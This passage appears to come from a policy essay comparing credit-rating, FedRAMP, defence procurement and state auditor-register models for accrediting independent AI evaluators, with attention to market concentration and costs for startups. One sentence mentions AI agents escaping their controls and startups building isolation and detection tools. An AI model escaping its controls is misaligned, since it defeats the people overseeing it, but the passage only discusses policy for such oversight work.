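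Egan-Jones, an agency with 20 analysts to Moody's 1,644, ran into this problem after a client ordered an unexpected number of ratings late in 2025. It asked for a temporary exemption, which the SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) said the refusal would stifle competition and argued that it had fewer conflicts than its rivals because most of its business came from investors rather than from borrowers paying for their own ratings. The company's account is partisan, but the arithmetic supports its claim that the rule burdens small firms more.

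A similar rule for AI evaluators would have barred Scale from testing a Google model at Google's request in 2025, because Google supplied about 17% of Scale's revenue in 2024. That seems good for independence, but the rule would also stop a testing startup with five equal customers from testing for any of them, since each supplies 20% of its revenue. A new firm would need more than ten customers of equal size to comply. Regulators could avoid this by exempting firms below a certain revenue for their first few years and requiring them to disclose their largest customers in the meantime.

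Egan-Jones had a second dispute with the SEC in 2026, over its bid to resume rating government and asset-backed securities after a ban more than ten years earlier. The SEC questioned whether the firm had adequate financial and managerial resources, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* that the SEC rejected the application on 12 August because it contained inaccurate information. Egan-Jones kept its registration for the other three classes and said it expected to address the SEC's concerns.

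Even when a register is legally open, its gatekeeper can be strict with small firms. Egan-Jones, however, knew why it was refused and could prepare a better application. A testing firm that wanted an agreement like Scale's in 2025 could not apply for one and would not have been told why it wasn't chosen.

### Accredited assessors of cloud security

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services, such as online storage, that federal agencies want to use. Private assessors inspect the services, and FedRAMP says the government bases its decisions on their findings. A cloud company that wants federal customers therefore has a strong reason to hire an assessor. Scale's voluntary channel did not have this source of demand.

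The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a nonprofit, examines firms that want to become assessors and recommends them to FedRAMP for approval. They have to meet several conditions:

- The firm complies with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and with FedRAMP's additional requirements.
- Its inspectors take part in a practical cybersecurity exercise. A2LA works with only one company, BCR Cyber, to run it.
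- Its penetration testers, who attack a system to find weaknesses, hold approved certifications, and the firm declares any foreign ownership, control or influence. FedRAMP's *A2LA Updates the R311* (2023) describes changes to both requirements.
- It holds ordinary accreditation as a cybersecurity inspection body for at least a year before applying, under a rule that A2LA (2018) announced.

A2LA reviews each assessor annually and repeats the full on-site assessment every two years, according to FedRAMP. These conditions do not require a firm to be large or well known, and they leave officials much less discretion than an informal search for a partner does.

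The conditions are still costly. A2LA quotes accreditation prices individually, so a startup cannot look them up. The year of waiting may well cost more than the fees. A new firm with five specialists at $200,000 each would spend $1 million on them that year. It could do other inspections, but would earn nothing from FedRAMP. A testing firm with no other business would find such a year difficult, and methods for testing AI models could change considerably before it ended.

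When ControlCase, a compliance company, became an assessor, it said that fewer than 40 firms had done so. Having dozens of approved firms gives cloud companies much more choice than having one, and it also helps keep assessments independent. Some cloud companies hire an assessor as a consultant to help prepare their security documents, and they can then hire a different firm to assess them. If a government approves only one tester, a developer that has already bought training data or advice from that tester cannot choose another.

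But approving many firms has not divided the market evenly. Coalfire, citing FedRAMP's data, says it is associated with 5,950 of the 11,738 recorded agency uses of approved services, or 50.7%. That is more than the next two assessors combined. Squaring 50.7 gives 2,570 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, so by share of recorded uses the market would be highly concentrated however small the other assessors were.

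This measure probably exaggerates Coalfire's share of assessment work. If one assessor inspected an email service that 300 agencies use, and a rival inspected ten specialised services that ten agencies each use, the first would have three times as many uses from a tenth of the work. Schellman, another assessor, calls itself the leading provider of FedRAMP assessments. Both companies' claims to be first are advertising, but both could be true because they count different things.

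Reputation seems to matter among assessors too. SecurityBrief UK reports that people in this market have long treated experience as an advantage, partly because an authorisation can require complicated technical testing and close work with agencies. A cloud company with a large federal contract at stake may reasonably prefer an assessor that has done the job many times. But less well-known assessors hold the same accreditation, and customers can switch to them without the government's permission.

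FedRAMP also plans to require assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their recognition. There should be enough work for assessors, including newcomers, to meet this requirement. According to FedRAMP, the programme's marketplace listed 557 certified services. If each were assessed once a year, that would make more than 1,100 assessments in two years, and 40 assessors would need only 80 of them. The rule mainly threatens firms that pass every check but still cannot find a customer. AI evaluation has far fewer developers, so an identical rule could remove competent testers because there was too little work.

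The Federation of American Scientists cited FedRAMP as an example for its proposal on frontier models because outside assessors do the technical work and government agencies make the final decision. The research centres the Federation suggested would be a much smaller and more established group than FedRAMP's assessors. Copying FedRAMP's open accreditation would help a new evaluator more than copying only its division of labour.

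### Open calls and narrow ones

Market shares after approval cannot show what would have happened without it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) had better evidence because the Air Force ranked the firms it rejected as well as those it chose.

The study concerns the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small firms for research and development. The Air Force traditionally specified in detail what it wanted. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes one of these "Conventional" topics, "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force began running "Open" competitions alongside these, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

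Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force gave awards to those ranked above a cutoff. Suppose ten firms win. The firms ranked tenth and eleventh are probably very similar, so if the tenth later does much better, the award is the likely reason. The research team compared winners and losers around many such cutoffs. Its data covered 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019, but the main analysis used 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had never won an award from the programme before. The team followed their results until early 2023.

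Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of a later Defense Department contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, a large effect given the sample average of roughly 17%. It also raised the chance of later venture capital investment by 12 points, against an average of about 7%, and the chance of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes.

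Conventional awards raised a firm's chance of winning further awards from the same programme, which Howell and colleagues described as "fostering incumbency" in the 2021 version of their paper. Open awards did not, at least in their first six years. A firm that repeatedly wins under narrow topics may simply be getting better at meeting the programme's requirements, without producing anything that the military later buys or that private investors want.

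The format of the competition seems to matter, as well as who enters. Howell and colleagues tested whether the Open competitions had attracted better firms, since their applicants were younger and less likely to have had defence contracts before. The results did not come mainly from the younger or smaller firms, and Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to Conventional competitions. Winning under a less specific Conventional topic also led to more patenting.

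Two members of the team had ties to the military. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell had an unpaid government position for the research. These ties are a reason for some caution, but the study's design leaves less room for favourable judgement than most evaluations of government programmes do, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the study by Howell and colleagues in 2025.

The effect on contracts is important for Scale because it shows that official selection can lead to later business even when nobody has to buy from the winners. However, the winners received money as well as recognition, and the study links their success partly to the prospect of a large military customer, which they could show to investors. The institute could not pay Scale under their agreement and had little money to buy anything afterwards. The study therefore supports the possibility that Scale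 gained from its selection but does not show how much.

Governments can reasonably use a narrow request for a chemical-weapons test, because officials know which dangers worry them and may not want to explain why. An open call is better for tools that contain AI systems. Officials are less likely to know all the ways a startup might isolate an AI agent or detect that it has escaped its controls, and a detailed request would tend to describe the products they had already seen.

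Open calls can also create new incumbents. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, got its first federal contract from an Open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril is not a typical winner, but its growth shows how quickly a successful entrant can become a large firm that later startups have to compete with.

### State registers of AI auditors

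California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on frontier developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One co-author works at Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for assessments, but the shortage of outside testers is real.

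Two other California measures deal with the testers themselves. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. The version legislators considered in 2025 also let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. SB 813 originally went further by having the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, and so a good reason to buy it even without a legal duty to do so. That would have made designation much more valuable to a testing organisation than a place on a register.

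Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so it creates demand for auditors as well as setting standards. It contrasts most clearly with Scale's agreement, under which a developer could decline testing altogether. A mandate makes the choice of auditors more important, because a firm left off the approved list would be shut out of the market.

A register open to everyone who qualifies keeps officials from choosing one firm, but developers may still hire only a few. Suppose a law covers eight developers and 40 auditors register. If each developer hires one auditor, at least 32 auditors get no work from the law that year. If five developers hire the same well-known firm and the other three each hire a different one, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 62.5² + 3 × 12.5², or 4,375, which is more concentrated than the market for credit ratings.

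Registration also requires fees, insurance and record-keeping, which, like security clearances, take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. A state could reduce this burden by setting fees according to revenue and by offering standard forms and shared insurance, but a careful application would still take staff time.

If registration were very cheap and easy, developers could look through a long list for an auditor likely to be lenient, and auditors, knowing this, would be tempted to be lenient. Rating agencies face the same temptation, which is one reason the SEC examines them every year. Its 2024 examinations found problems that would not be visible from a register entry. At one small agency, a senior employee with a role in sales had talked to an analyst about changing numerous ratings, and the agency then called a rating committee at short notice. The agency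 denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. A medium-sized agency failed to notice for about five years that it was not applying all the relevant methods to one borrower.

A state could also assign auditors from the register in turn instead of letting developers choose. With eight developers and 20 qualified auditors, each auditor, including little-known ones, would get an assignment every two and a half years. Reputation would be less of an advantage, and auditors would gain less by being lenient. But an inexperienced team would sometimes audit the world's most capable model, so the state would need to test competence more strictly before adding anyone to the register. The SEC sent Congress a study of assigned credit ratings in December 2012 but has not introduced such a system.

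If a state bars auditors from selling other products to the developers they audit, a containment startup might have to choose between auditing developers and selling to them. A firm that sells a developer monitoring software, for example, could not also judge whether that software works. The startup might earn more by not registering as an auditor and selling developers the controls they need to pass audits.
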